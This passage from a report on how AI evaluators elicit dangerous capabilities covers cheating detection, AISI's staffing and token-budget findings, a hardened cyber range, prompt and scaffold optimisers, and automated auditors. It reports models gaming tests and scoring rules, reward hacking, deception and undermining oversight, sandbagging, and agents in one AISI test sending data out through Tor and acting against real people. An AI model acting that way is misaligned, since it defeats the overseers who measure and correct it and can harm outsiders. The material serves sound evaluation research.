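Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in the Cybench analysis tried to guess a flag at least once, and none guessed right.

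CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how the search worked. Three AI models read each transcript along with the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to count and what to leave out. The list also had an "other" category for new tricks. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases where the average was at least 5. People then checked every successful cheat CAISI reported, though the AI reviewers may have missed some.

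CAISI warns that spot checks may miss behaviour this rare. Someone who read a random 50 of o4-mini's 498 transcripts would have had almost a 60% chance of missing all five bad ones.

### Eleven hours or 270

Cheating can raise a score by far more than it did for Codex-Max. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

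This may not all be an artefact. Finding a hidden test suite takes skill, and a tester interested in hacking might want to credit it. But the time horizon is supposed to measure how well a model does the task it was given. This behaviour may well come from post-training, since CAISI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have described coding agents that found ways to pass tests during training without doing the work.

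Its own measurement was so uncertain that METR relied partly on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. METR had recognised the artefact on its own, but it couldn't get a reliable score free of the artefact, so it depended more on OpenAI.

### Does a reader need to have worked at a developer?

Little in these reviews seems to have required intuition that people can acquire only at an AI developer. Anyone who opened B4's transcripts would have seen the refusals. CAISI's reviewers, most of which were software, worked from written definitions. Deciding doubtful cases was harder, as when METR's staff rejected 13 of the 27 runs that their monitor had flagged for cheating. Such decisions require experience with the tasks and with how agents behave, but not necessarily a job at a developer.

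Testers have also started to write the method down. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) combines the practices of AISI, CAISI, METR and several other organizations. It recommends sampling runs that hit a limit, runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, and runs from models that solve hard tasks but fail easy ones. In its worked example, agents did unexpectedly badly on hacking exercises, and the transcripts showed some of them declining steps as "too dangerous". A search for words like "sorry" caught a few cases but missed many, because models worded their refusals differently, especially across generations.

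That is one reason to think experience with artefacts goes out of date quickly. In AISI's study, the newest model from each developer almost never asked for help or declared a task impossible in the messages AISI scanned. CAISI caught o4-mini gaming the software tests five times but never caught GPT-5 doing so. METR had found only 14 cheating runs by Codex-Max, but about seven months later cheating was METR's main difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol. A recruit who knew every quirk of a 2024 model would have to relearn most of what they knew. The broad types of artefact last longer, since METR's 2024 guidelines already listed refusing and giving up early.

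Current staff can keep up with the changes and explain things that outsiders can only notice. AISI could count how rarely A3 and A4 reasoned, but the developer might have known at once whether a setting was wrong. OpenAI also notes in its system card that it ran its own tests for dangerous capabilities with GPT-5 set to give longer answers than customers could then select, and that this setting can change scores. OpenAI could explain this in a sentence, but an outside tester wouldn't have learned it from transcripts.

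Developers don't always understand their own models, though. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, the smaller GPT-5-thinking-mini did much better than GPT-5-thinking. OpenAI said the likely reason was that the larger model typically did less work on each attempt. If so, the larger model's score may understate its ability. OpenAI also warned that better elicitation could substantially raise the results on another set of hacking tests.

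OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 7 November and confirmed on 11 November that it was final. On 12 November it told METR that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected the results in its report after that notice and sent OpenAI a preliminary version two days later. OpenAI's staff apparently hadn't noticed the bug when they handed the model over, so working at the developer hadn't been enough to spot it.

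Nobody seems to have compared a post-training team with experienced outsiders on the same transcripts.

### More than a questionnaire

METR got much more access in 2026. For its first Frontier Risk Report, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies again made a statement about training, saying they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. But METR also received information about the models' architecture, and concluded from it that the models couldn't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. It also ran its own experiments, including tests of how well models did on four benchmarks without written reasoning.

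For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers to questions from that project and gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning. It also supplied a "railfree" version, which apparently lacks the usual safety restrictions and so should avoid many refusals like B4's, and told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company. METR took some reassurance from how openly the model misbehaved, but warned that a later model with a cleaner record might have learned to avoid detection. METR said an ordinary test before release could not rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

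Some outsiders have had a little of that access. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and another later did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research. Both times, they found new vulnerabilities. The work was on monitoring, so it may not have taught the visitors much about elicitation, but a tester could spend three weeks with a post-training team on similar terms.

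## How the UK AI Security Institute built an elicitation staff

METR got facts from OpenAI by sending it questions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also hired people who used to work at AI developers and teamed them with people who had not. AISI started in 2023 with almost no staff, so its history is a fair test of whether a government can hire people with elicitation skill. It tells us less about whether those hires can teach the skill to others, because AISI publishes little about who learned what from whom.

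### From one researcher to more than a hundred

In June 2023 the government department that houses AISI employed one frontier AI researcher, who had paused a PhD to join. Eleven weeks later the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), as AISI was then called, reported a team with more than 50 years of combined experience "at the frontier of AI". Its recruits came from DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and non-profits such as Redwood Research. In October its chair, Hogarth, wrote in *Frontier AI Taskforce* that the total was 150 years. By February 2024 it was 168 years, and AISI had recruited 23 technical researchers. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, called the total years of experience the institute's "core KPI", or main measure of progress. AISI had over 30 technical researchers by that May, according to its *Fourth progress report*, and now has more than 100 technical staff.

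The Taskforce credited its first researcher, the PhD student, with three years of frontier experience, so university research seems to count toward the KPI. The KPI therefore doesn't measure time spent at AI developers specifically.

Recruiting was hard. Computer Weekly quotes the Taskforce as saying that it "can't compete on compensation", and that researchers are also drawn to leading AI organisations by what they can learn there. The Taskforce didn't mention elicitation as one of the things they learn.

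### Where the senior staff came from

AISI's own publications document most of its leaders' careers. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* and UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) cover the two most recent directors.

| Person | Role at AISI | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, now vice-chair | Led OpenAI's governance team |
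| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, then chief scientist | Google Brain, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Pawan Mudigonda | Research director | Google DeepMind |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | Machine learning at Oxford |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director | Cognitive neuroscience at Oxford |
| Oliver Ilott | First director | The prime minister's office |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | Chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
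| Henry de Zoete | Director since August 2026 | Government AI adviser and tech founder |

Three of the eight came from AI developers. Irving led an OpenAI team that worked on aligning language models, which is close to post-training. Mudigonda was on the team behind AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and improve programs, and probably learned something about scaffolds there. Leung worked on governance and is unlikely to have learned much about tuning a model. Irving has since left the institute and now advises it, according to *Reflections on AISI*.

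AISI's research directors probably don't spend most of their time reading failed transcripts. Some of its roughly 100 technical staff do that work. AISI doesn't say how many of those staff came from AI developers, so outsiders can't tell how many of its elicitation specialists learned elicitation at a developer.

### Passing the skill around

Besides using the checklist and the working group, AISI's researchers write up their elicitation experiments, including the failed ones, in a consistent format, partly so that colleagues don't repeat them. Someone testing hacking can then learn that a prompting trick did nothing for the team testing criminal misuse. Collins's laser builders could learn about such failures only by visiting another laboratory and thinking to ask.

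Shared software also passes on know-how. Inspect comes with a standard agent loop and a method for summarising a long run when the model nears the limit of what it can take in. A recruit who accepts these defaults benefits from a colleague's trial and error without having to hear about it. Ilott and Leung report in *Our First Year* that other governments and some of the leading AI developers also use Inspect, so some of this engineering has passed from an outside tester to the developers.

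AISI also exchanges knowledge with outsiders in person. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, a staff member explained the limitations AISI had found in capture-the-flag tests and how it designs larger tests. A 2024 agreement with its American counterpart provides for "expert talent transfers".

None of this shows that the teaching works. AISI hasn't published anything on how quickly newcomers improve, or whether they become as good as the people who came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Hiring those people wasn't immediately enough, either. In October 2024, months after Leung and Irving had both joined, AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to elicit nearly as much capability as a well-motivated attacker could.

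### Twenty times the tokens

AISI's best-documented elicitation finding is that its own tests had been stopping too early. It had estimated the growth of models' hacking ability with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, it raised the limit to 50 million on a subset of its private hacking tasks. Models kept track of these long runs by summarising their earlier work. They solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit went from 10 million to 50 million. The average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

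Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, which gives

$$s(T)\approx a+b\log_2 T$$

where $s$ is the success rate, $T$ is the number of tokens allowed, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the tasks. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so $b$ is around 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens, and the average run could cost up to $250. A tester with many tasks and several runs of each would soon notice the bill.

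A follow-up, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expressed the effect as a time horizon at an 80% chance of success, whereas METR had used 50%. For the best models, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made the trend over the past year's models about 60% steeper. AISI had therefore underestimated both the level of hacking ability and how fast it was growing.

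This wasn't careless, because the performance of most earlier models levelled off quickly as the budget grew. AISI says extra budget began to matter much more with models released from November 2025. A budget that was adequate for one generation of models then contributed to under-elicitation in the next, and even people with experience at a developer would have had to check it again.

In the full paper behind the follow-up, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used one simple scaffold for every model in their main experiment and did not tailor it to each benchmark. They combined larger token budgets with summaries and repeated submissions, and describe the result as a lower bound on what simple methods can bring out. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%, but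 on a set of health questions every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget.

Some of the gain came from letting models try again. In one version of the experiment, the software reported whether each answer was right and let the model submit up to 999. That is realistic for a hacker, who can usually see whether an attack worked, but much less so for someone who can't check the model's answers.

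A tester with enough money can raise a limit without special skill, as long as it suspects that the limit matters. Irregular, a private testing firm that worked with AISI on the March study, saw the same pattern on its own tasks when it allowed agents 1,000 turns. But the effect may not be universal, since a larger budget had barely changed METR's result for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code.

### Zero Energy

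*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) describes Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range, which is a simulated network for practising attacks. It represents a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research domains that each have their own accounts. AISI didn't plant a route in. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security.

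The agent started on a computer with hacking tools and network access but no account in any of the three domains. AISI told it to recover a scrambled copy of the administrator's password for the research domain and gave it no further guidance.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
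| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | – | – |

An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The times and costs come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Shanklin reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) that AISI had expected the range to hold out "for a lot longer".

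GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so the 50-million limit from March would have cut off at least half of its runs. If AISI counted tokens the same way both times, it would have reported a success rate of at most 50% under that limit. Under the old limit of 2.5 million, it would very probably have reported zero, and someone might have concluded that the model couldn't attack a hardened network.

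AISI also disclosed a mistake that made the test easier. AISI had intended the agent to break into the outward-facing computers before it could reach protected internal systems, but a misconfigured router let it skip that step by disguising its connections as coming from inside the network. Unlike most elicitation errors, this one could only have helped the models, and nobody knows how they would have done with the router set up properly.

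Other conditions also favoured the attacker. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it worked badly on the simulated machines. But AISI thinks a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could have improved the results. This matters most for GPT-5.6 Sol, since AISI's elicitation might partly explain its failures. The Astra models' results could improve only in speed and cost.

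### Compared with the developers and another tester

There seems to be no published case in which AISI and a developer scored the same model on the same tasks under similar conditions. McFadyen and colleagues come closest, since they used several public benchmarks. But they ran at most 100 tasks from each, with much larger budgets than usual, and they warn against comparing their scores directly with published ones.

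In August OpenAI said Astra's preliminary test results were strong enough that it couldn't rule out its "Critical" level for hacking. A model can reach this level by carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy tests something close to that, and AISI says its result supports the Critical rating that OpenAI gave both models. OpenAI had therefore seen the danger months before AISI published, and AISI added independent evidence.

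Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* was more cautious than AISI, concluding that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI may have elicited more from the model, but Irregular used different targets, which may have been harder. On Irregular's short network-attack exercises, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. On Zero Energy, one model always succeeded and the other never did. The choice of test can evidently change how two models compare, so Irregular's more cautious verdict isn't good evidence that its elicitation was weaker.

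### Did the former developer staff make the difference?

AISI's results don't show that outsiders could have done this alone, because some of its staff used to work at AI developers. They may have told colleagues which failures were shallow, or recognized when a score was suspiciously low. A published description of AISI's methods wouldn't include that kind of help.

AISI has other advantages that a typical outsider lacks. Its collaborations with AI companies give it "privileged access to their development approaches", so the companies' current employees may have taught it things that its own recruits didn't know. As a trusted partner, it can have developers switch off their hacking filters. It has £66 million a year and priority access to government computing. But it has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs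 a Second Act*), so it could lose its access even if its staff stayed.

Still, the methods AISI has published needed very little that only a developer's staff could know. The token study needed a larger budget and a summary of earlier work. Zero Energy needed people who understood corporate networks, and AISI got help with that from a security company and a government agency. Even in the sandbagging game, AISI's blue team missed a model mainly because the team ran out of time. These cases suggest that a mixed team can do good work and that AISI's visible successes don't depend on secrets from a developer. Outsiders can't tell whether those successes depended on the judgement of a few people.

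AISI could find out more easily than anyone else whether working at a developer makes people better at elicitation, because its researchers already record their elicitation experiments, including the failures. It could compare the gains made by people who had worked at developers with those made by people who hadn't, but it would have to account for their different tasks and the fact that they could read each other's notes.

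### Institutes with fewer such staff

A newer institute with few former developer employees would make a better comparison, but it is hard to find one that developed its skills independently. Ten other countries now have similar bodies, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain often helped to set them up. If one of them did well with AISI's software and advice, that would show that governments can pass on the know-how, but not that the institute had worked it out for itself. Joint tests don't show each institute's skills separately either. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for example, presents British and American work on a Chinese model as a single assessment.

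Newer institutes would also need to learn how to contain the agents they test. In July 2026 AISI's monitoring detected data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI had given its agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, and some had acted against real people outside the test. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. AISI resumed most of its testing about two months after the incident. Several teams and the National Cyber Security Centre had worked on the changes. A small institute could quickly copy AISI's prompts and token limits, but it would struggle to spare that many people.

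## Software that searches for prompts and scaffolds

An institute short of experienced people could leave some of the tuning to software. Programs can now try dozens or hundreds of prompts or scaffolds on scored tasks and keep whatever works best. The software runs without guidance from a post-training team, so any improvement it finds is available to testers who have never worked at a developer.

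### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Most prompt optimisers work in roughly the same way. A model proposes changes to a prompt, and the software scores each new version on a tuning set, keeps the best versions for further changes, and computes the final score on a held-out set. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimiser that later papers often use as the baseline to beat.

GEPA starts with a simple prompt and divides its tuning tasks into two groups. In each round, it picks one of the prompts it has kept and runs it on a few tasks from the first group. It then shows the transcripts, scores and any error messages to a model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt scores higher than the old one on the same few tasks, GEPA keeps it and scores it on the whole second group. When GEPA has used up its allotted trials, it returns the prompt with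 the highest average score on the second group.

A search that always rewrites its current best prompt tends to get stuck. GEPA instead keeps the prompts that do best on at least one task, and picks one to rewrite with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which it does best. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the best prompt.

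HotpotQA is a benchmark of questions that require facts from several documents. The starting prompt did little more than instruct the model to produce a second search query. GEPA's final prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini added that the query should target whatever the first search had missed. For example, if the first document gave the population of a small parish and the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region. Someone who had read a dozen failed runs might well have written the same advice. GPT-4.1 Mini's score rose from 38% to 69%.

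Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2 and Qwen3 8B's from 45.2 to 54.9. On Qwen3 8B, it used between 1,839 and 7,051 trials per benchmark. Reinforcement learning used 24,000 trials and gained 3.7 points on average, though it did better than GEPA on one set of mathematics problems.

GEPA doesn't need the model's weights, so outside testers can use it on a closed model. The number of trials is a bigger obstacle. Trials are cheap when each one is a short question, but AISI's long hacking runs cost around $10 each, so 1,839 of them would cost about $18,000.

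### Against a hand-written prompt

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) compares GEPA with a human-written prompt and with the one-line prompt GEPA started from, using the same held-out tasks for all three.

| Benchmark | Model | One-line prompt | GEPA | Hand-written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.2 | 90.8 | 87.2 |
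| | Qwen3.8-27B | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.8 |
| HotpotQA | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.5 | 80.9 | 79.4 |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 82.2 | 82.2 | 79.7 |

GEPA found a better prompt for mathematics than the person wrote. On HotpotQA, it found nothing better than the one-line prompt, and both models did slightly worse with the person's prompt.

Much of DeepSeek's gain in mathematics came from formatting. GEPA's prompt instructed the model to output only the final answer, to give exact values instead of decimals, and to write multiple-choice letters in the format the benchmark required. METR would classify the failures that these instructions fixed as spurious. GEPA found the fixes in 445 trials, using Claude Opus 4.8 to rewrite the prompt.

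The comparison didn't control for effort. Giummarra and colleagues don't report how long the person spent on the hand-written prompt, and they used it as it was, so they may have compared a search with something close to a first draft. In a pilot that started from a hand-tuned prompt, neither GEPA nor a second optimiser found any improvement. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) reports that GEPA improved on a hand-written prompt by 1.5 and 2.8 points on two measures, while making it about four and a half times as long.

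A tuning score can be misleading. The second optimiser, SkillOpt, raised Qwen's HotpotQA score by 15.6 points on the items it used for selection but lowered it by 3.2 points on the held-out items.

An optimiser's prompts may not help much on tasks they weren't tuned for. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) introduces BudgetAPO, which beat GEPA by 20 points on HotpotQA when both were limited to a few trials. Across five tasks, BudgetAPO's prompts gained 7.1 points on the task they were tuned for and lost 0.3 on the others. A tester would therefore have to run a new search for each kind of task.

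Few practitioners had adopted these tools by late 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 9% of the deployed agents in its survey used a prompt optimiser, while people had written the prompts for 79%, often with a model's help.

### When the software writes the scaffold

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) extended the search from prompts to code. A "meta agent" reads an archive of earlier agents, describes an idea for a new one, writes the code, and checks twice that the design is novel. The software then scores the new agent on validation tasks and adds it to the archive. If the code crashes, the meta agent can try to repair it up to five times.

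In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, to search for scaffolds. It could open the code, scores and full logs of every scaffold it had already tried, and in the most demanding setting it read a median of 82 files before each new proposal. A typical run tested about 60 scaffolds and took a few hours.

Claude found much better scaffolds when it could read the logs. On a text-classification problem, the best scaffold scored 56.7% on the tuning tasks when Claude could read the logs, but 41.3% when it saw only code and scores. Giving it summaries of the logs didn't help. Palisade's team had also made most of its progress on InterCode-CTF by reading logs.

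Lee and colleagues also tried Meta-Harness on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks for which several teams had built scaffolds by hand. With Opus 4.6, the Meta-Harness scaffold solved 76.4% of the tasks. The best hand-built scaffold solved 81.8%, though Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce that figure from its public code, and the next best solved 75.3%. Claude Code, as Anthropic ships it, solved 58.0%.

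This result is impressive for a few hours' search, but it isn't quite a win over human engineers. Meta-Harness started from two strong hand-built scaffolds and beat the better one by 1.7 points, or about one and a half tasks. The search and the final score used the same 89 tasks, so even that small lead may be overstated.

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, kept the final test tasks hidden. They had five frontier models improve simple scaffolds for four benchmarks, in 180 main runs, and measured the gain as

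$$g=\frac{s_{\text{final}}-s_{\text{start}}}{1-s_{\text{start}}}$$

where the two scores are the scaffold's success rates after and before the search. A gain of 1 would mean a perfect final score. Claude Opus 5 was the best optimiser. Its gains in the configuration that ranked highest imply the final scores below, next to those of the best of five public scaffolds that Ursekar and colleagues ran unmodified.

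| Benchmark | Starting scaffold | After Claude Opus 5's search | Best public scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (questions about business documents) | 34% | 76% | 73% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed set of documents) | 46% | 76% | 70% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 24% | 45% | 61% |
| GAIA (questions for a general assistant) | 0% | 41% | 51% |

The search did slightly better than the best public scaffold on two benchmarks and clearly worse on the other two. The comparison is rough because nobody had tuned the public scaffolds for these tasks, and because OpenCode, the public scaffold that scored 61% on Terminal-Bench, scored only 38% when Ursekar and colleagues used it as a starting scaffold.

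Search helped much less when the starting scaffold was already good. On Terminal-Bench the average gain was 0.31 when it started from a stub that did nothing, 0.13 from a simple working scaffold and 0.02 from OpenCode. The software can therefore supply much of what an unskilled tester lacks, but a tester who already has a strong scaffold can expect little gain from it.

Ursekar and colleagues also found that optimisers which spent more of their time reading results tended to gain less, which seems to contradict the Meta-Harness experiment by Lee and colleagues. But optimisers may read more because they are struggling. The Meta-Harness experiment varied only what the optimiser could see, so it is better evidence, though it covers only one problem.

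Anthropic's staff trained Claude, the optimising model, and it may have picked up some of what they know about agents. If so, these results are weaker evidence that the skill can be rediscovered from scratch, but the inside knowledge makes no practical difference to a tester who can rent the model.

### Automated auditors

Other tools automate talking to a model and judging its behaviour. The best known is Petri, which Anthropic open-sourced in October 2025. A person writes a short instruction describing a situation to explore. An "auditor" model then simulates users and tools in a multi-turn conversation with the model being tested, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for worrying behaviour, such as deception. Anthropic says a researcher can test an idea this way with "only minutes of hands-on effort".

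In Petri's first trial, Anthropic ran 111 such instructions on 14 frontier models and found behaviors including deception and attempts to undermine oversight. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AISI has also used it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make it harder for models to notice that they are being tested.

Petri saves a human tester from inventing each message, faking each tool result and reading every transcript in full. The tester still decides which situations to explore and whether the judge's definition of bad behaviour is sensible. Published comparisons of Petri with skilled human auditors who had the same model and the same amount of time are hard to find. Petri mainly measures what a model tends to do, whereas a capability test measures how much the model can do when it tries, so Petri replaces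 little of the elicitation work on a hacking or biology test.

### Two researchers against nine agents

No published study seems to have compared skilled human elicitors with an automated search on the same dangerous-capability test and with the same budget. The closest comparisons come from alignment research, the work of making models behave as their developers intend.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, many of them wrong. They scored each method on a scale from 0, the weak model's performance, to 1, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The problem is close to elicitation because the aim is to bring out an ability that the trainer cannot demonstrate.

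Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000 in computing and model use. The researchers' time would have cost about the same, $16,800, if they worked eight-hour days at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid in a later study.

The comparison favored the agents, though, because the researchers were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones and check their score on the test set as often as they liked. The agents' best method carried over to mathematics and programming data, but another leading method failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspected that they had elicited the model badly by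 asking it only for one-letter answers.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used many more people. They gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ways to train away faults such as flattery and deception. Teams of five agents worked on the same faults. On all seven faults for which people had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

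An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so running five agents for 6.4 hours comes to roughly $130, plus graphics processors. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. But the researchers never saw how their ideas scored and couldn't revise them, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. For that reason, Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison. They also gave some agents a human idea to start from, and those agents did no better than the rest.

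A fair elicitation test between experienced testers and an optimiser would let both use their scores to revise their work. An institute could give both the same new model, tuning tasks and total budget, then compare their results on held-out tasks.

### What people still supply

People chose the scoring rule in all these experiments. The agents in Wen and colleagues' study found ways around it that the researchers had not predicted. On the mathematics data, the agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On the programming data, they ran the code to see whether it worked, so they didn't need the weak model's answers. They also worked out some of the hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

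A tester who looked only at the final score would have taken these for successes. Someone has to check how the score went up, which takes the kind of transcript reading that METR and CAISI do. Software can also help with this. Chen and colleagues used models to check all 1,601 of their agents' methods and found cheating in 39. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

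People also choose the tuning tasks. Chen and colleagues found that agents that worked on a single benchmark produced methods that didn't generalise, so their main experiments used three to five for each fault. Choosing a varied set requires knowledge of the subject, such as knowing which hacking exercises resemble real attacks.

An optimiser will use whatever budget it gets, so someone still has to judge how much effort an attacker would make. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes aiming for more effort than an attacker would make as probably too conservative.

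### Dangerous tasks without a score

Software that searches for better prompts needs a way to measure how well each one works. This is easy in hacking, where software can check whether the agent found the flag. It is much harder in biology, because testers will not make a pathogen to check a model's instructions. They use stand-ins such as multiple-choice questions or experts' ratings, and an optimiser may find a prompt that improves results on the stand-in but not on the real task. Chen and colleagues make the same point about rare alignment failures, where their agents have "nothing to hill-climb against" without a benchmark.

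Even a good scoring rule gives little guidance when the model nearly always fails. Suppose a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, and a new prompt would double that. On 50 tuning tasks, the old prompt has about a 60% chance of scoring zero and the new one about a 36% chance, so the two will often get the same score.

Richer feedback can help. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to improve the programs GPT-4o wrote for an unusual AMD chip. When GPT-4o made repeated attempts with error messages, its programs used 4% of the chip's capacity on average. GEPA raised this to 31%, partly by looking up the relevant pages of technical manuals whenever a program failed. It tuned on the same tasks it was trying to solve, which would be a mistake in an ordinary benchmark but is fine when testing whether the model can do a particular job at all. For a dangerous task, an expert in the subject would again have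 to supply the equivalent of the error messages and the manual.

### If the optimiser holds back

A tester who wants the best optimiser for a frontier model will often use that same model or a closely related one. A model that sandbags on a test may also sandbag when asked to improve that test.

The scored tuning set protects against a reluctant optimiser that proposes bad prompts, but not against one that fails to propose good ones, because the search can only select from the prompts it is given. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to look for instructions that would make a model do worse. They found one that looked harmless but cut GPT-5 Mini's score on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%. If a reluctant optimiser put a similar instruction in a prompt, the score would drop and the search would discard the prompt.

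An optimiser that held back would be hard to tell from a weak one. In HarnessOpt-Bench, Claude Opus 5 achieved an average gain of 0.63 on OfficeQA, while GPT-5.6 Terra achieved 0.24 working in the same coding software. Nothing suggests that Terra was holding back, but a tester who had used only Terra wouldn't have known how much it had missed.

Using optimisers from two or three developers would help, since they are less likely to all hold back in the same way. The tester could also plant a fault in the starting scaffold, such as a limit that hides half of every output, and see whether the optimiser repairs it. A model that detected the test could still repair that fault and leave other faults in place.

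## Whether better models need less skilled elicitation

Prompt optimisers do some of the tuning for testers. Better models might make much of it unnecessary, because a model that follows instructions well shouldn't need carefully tuned prompts. Outside testers would then catch up with developers' staff without learning anything new, because elicitation would take less skill.

Developers already build into their models some of what testers used to add. GPT-4 did far better in METR's simplest scaffold after OpenAI had post-trained it. The newest models in AISI's transcripts almost never asked for help, so a prompt telling them that nobody will answer helps little.

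The counterargument is that testers give models harder tasks as the models improve. Once a model can reliably do a ten-minute exercise, testers move on to one that takes hours, where the agent can fail in new ways, such as forgetting what it has learned or stopping too soon. AISI's old token limit had little effect on the measured performance of earlier models but hid much of what models released from November 2025 onward could do.

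Very high or very low scores can also make good elicitation look less valuable than it is. Suppose a better scaffold multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by $k$. A success rate of $p$ then becomes

$$p'=\frac{kp}{1-p+kp}$$

If skilled elicitation multiplies a model's odds of success by $k=3.3$, a model that succeeds 50% of the time gains 27 percentage points, one that succeeds 90% of the time gains 7, and one that succeeds 2% of the time gains 4. The gain on an old benchmark may therefore shrink only because the benchmark has become easy.

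### Five models on GAIA

Starace (2026), an independent researcher, tested the argument directly in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. Before collecting data, Starace registered a prediction that the choice of scaffold would matter less for frontier models than for mid-tier ones.

GAIA questions require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 harder ones from Level 2, and planned three attempts at each question for every combination of model and scaffold. The first scaffold was the ReAct loop that comes with AISI's Inspect software. The second, loosely modelled on METR's Triframe, had the model plan, act and review its progress in separate roles. In the third, the model wrote a plan without using tools and then followed it from a fresh prompt.

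The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold, excluding runs that crashed because of a particular software bug.

| Model | Gap at Level 1 | Gap at Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
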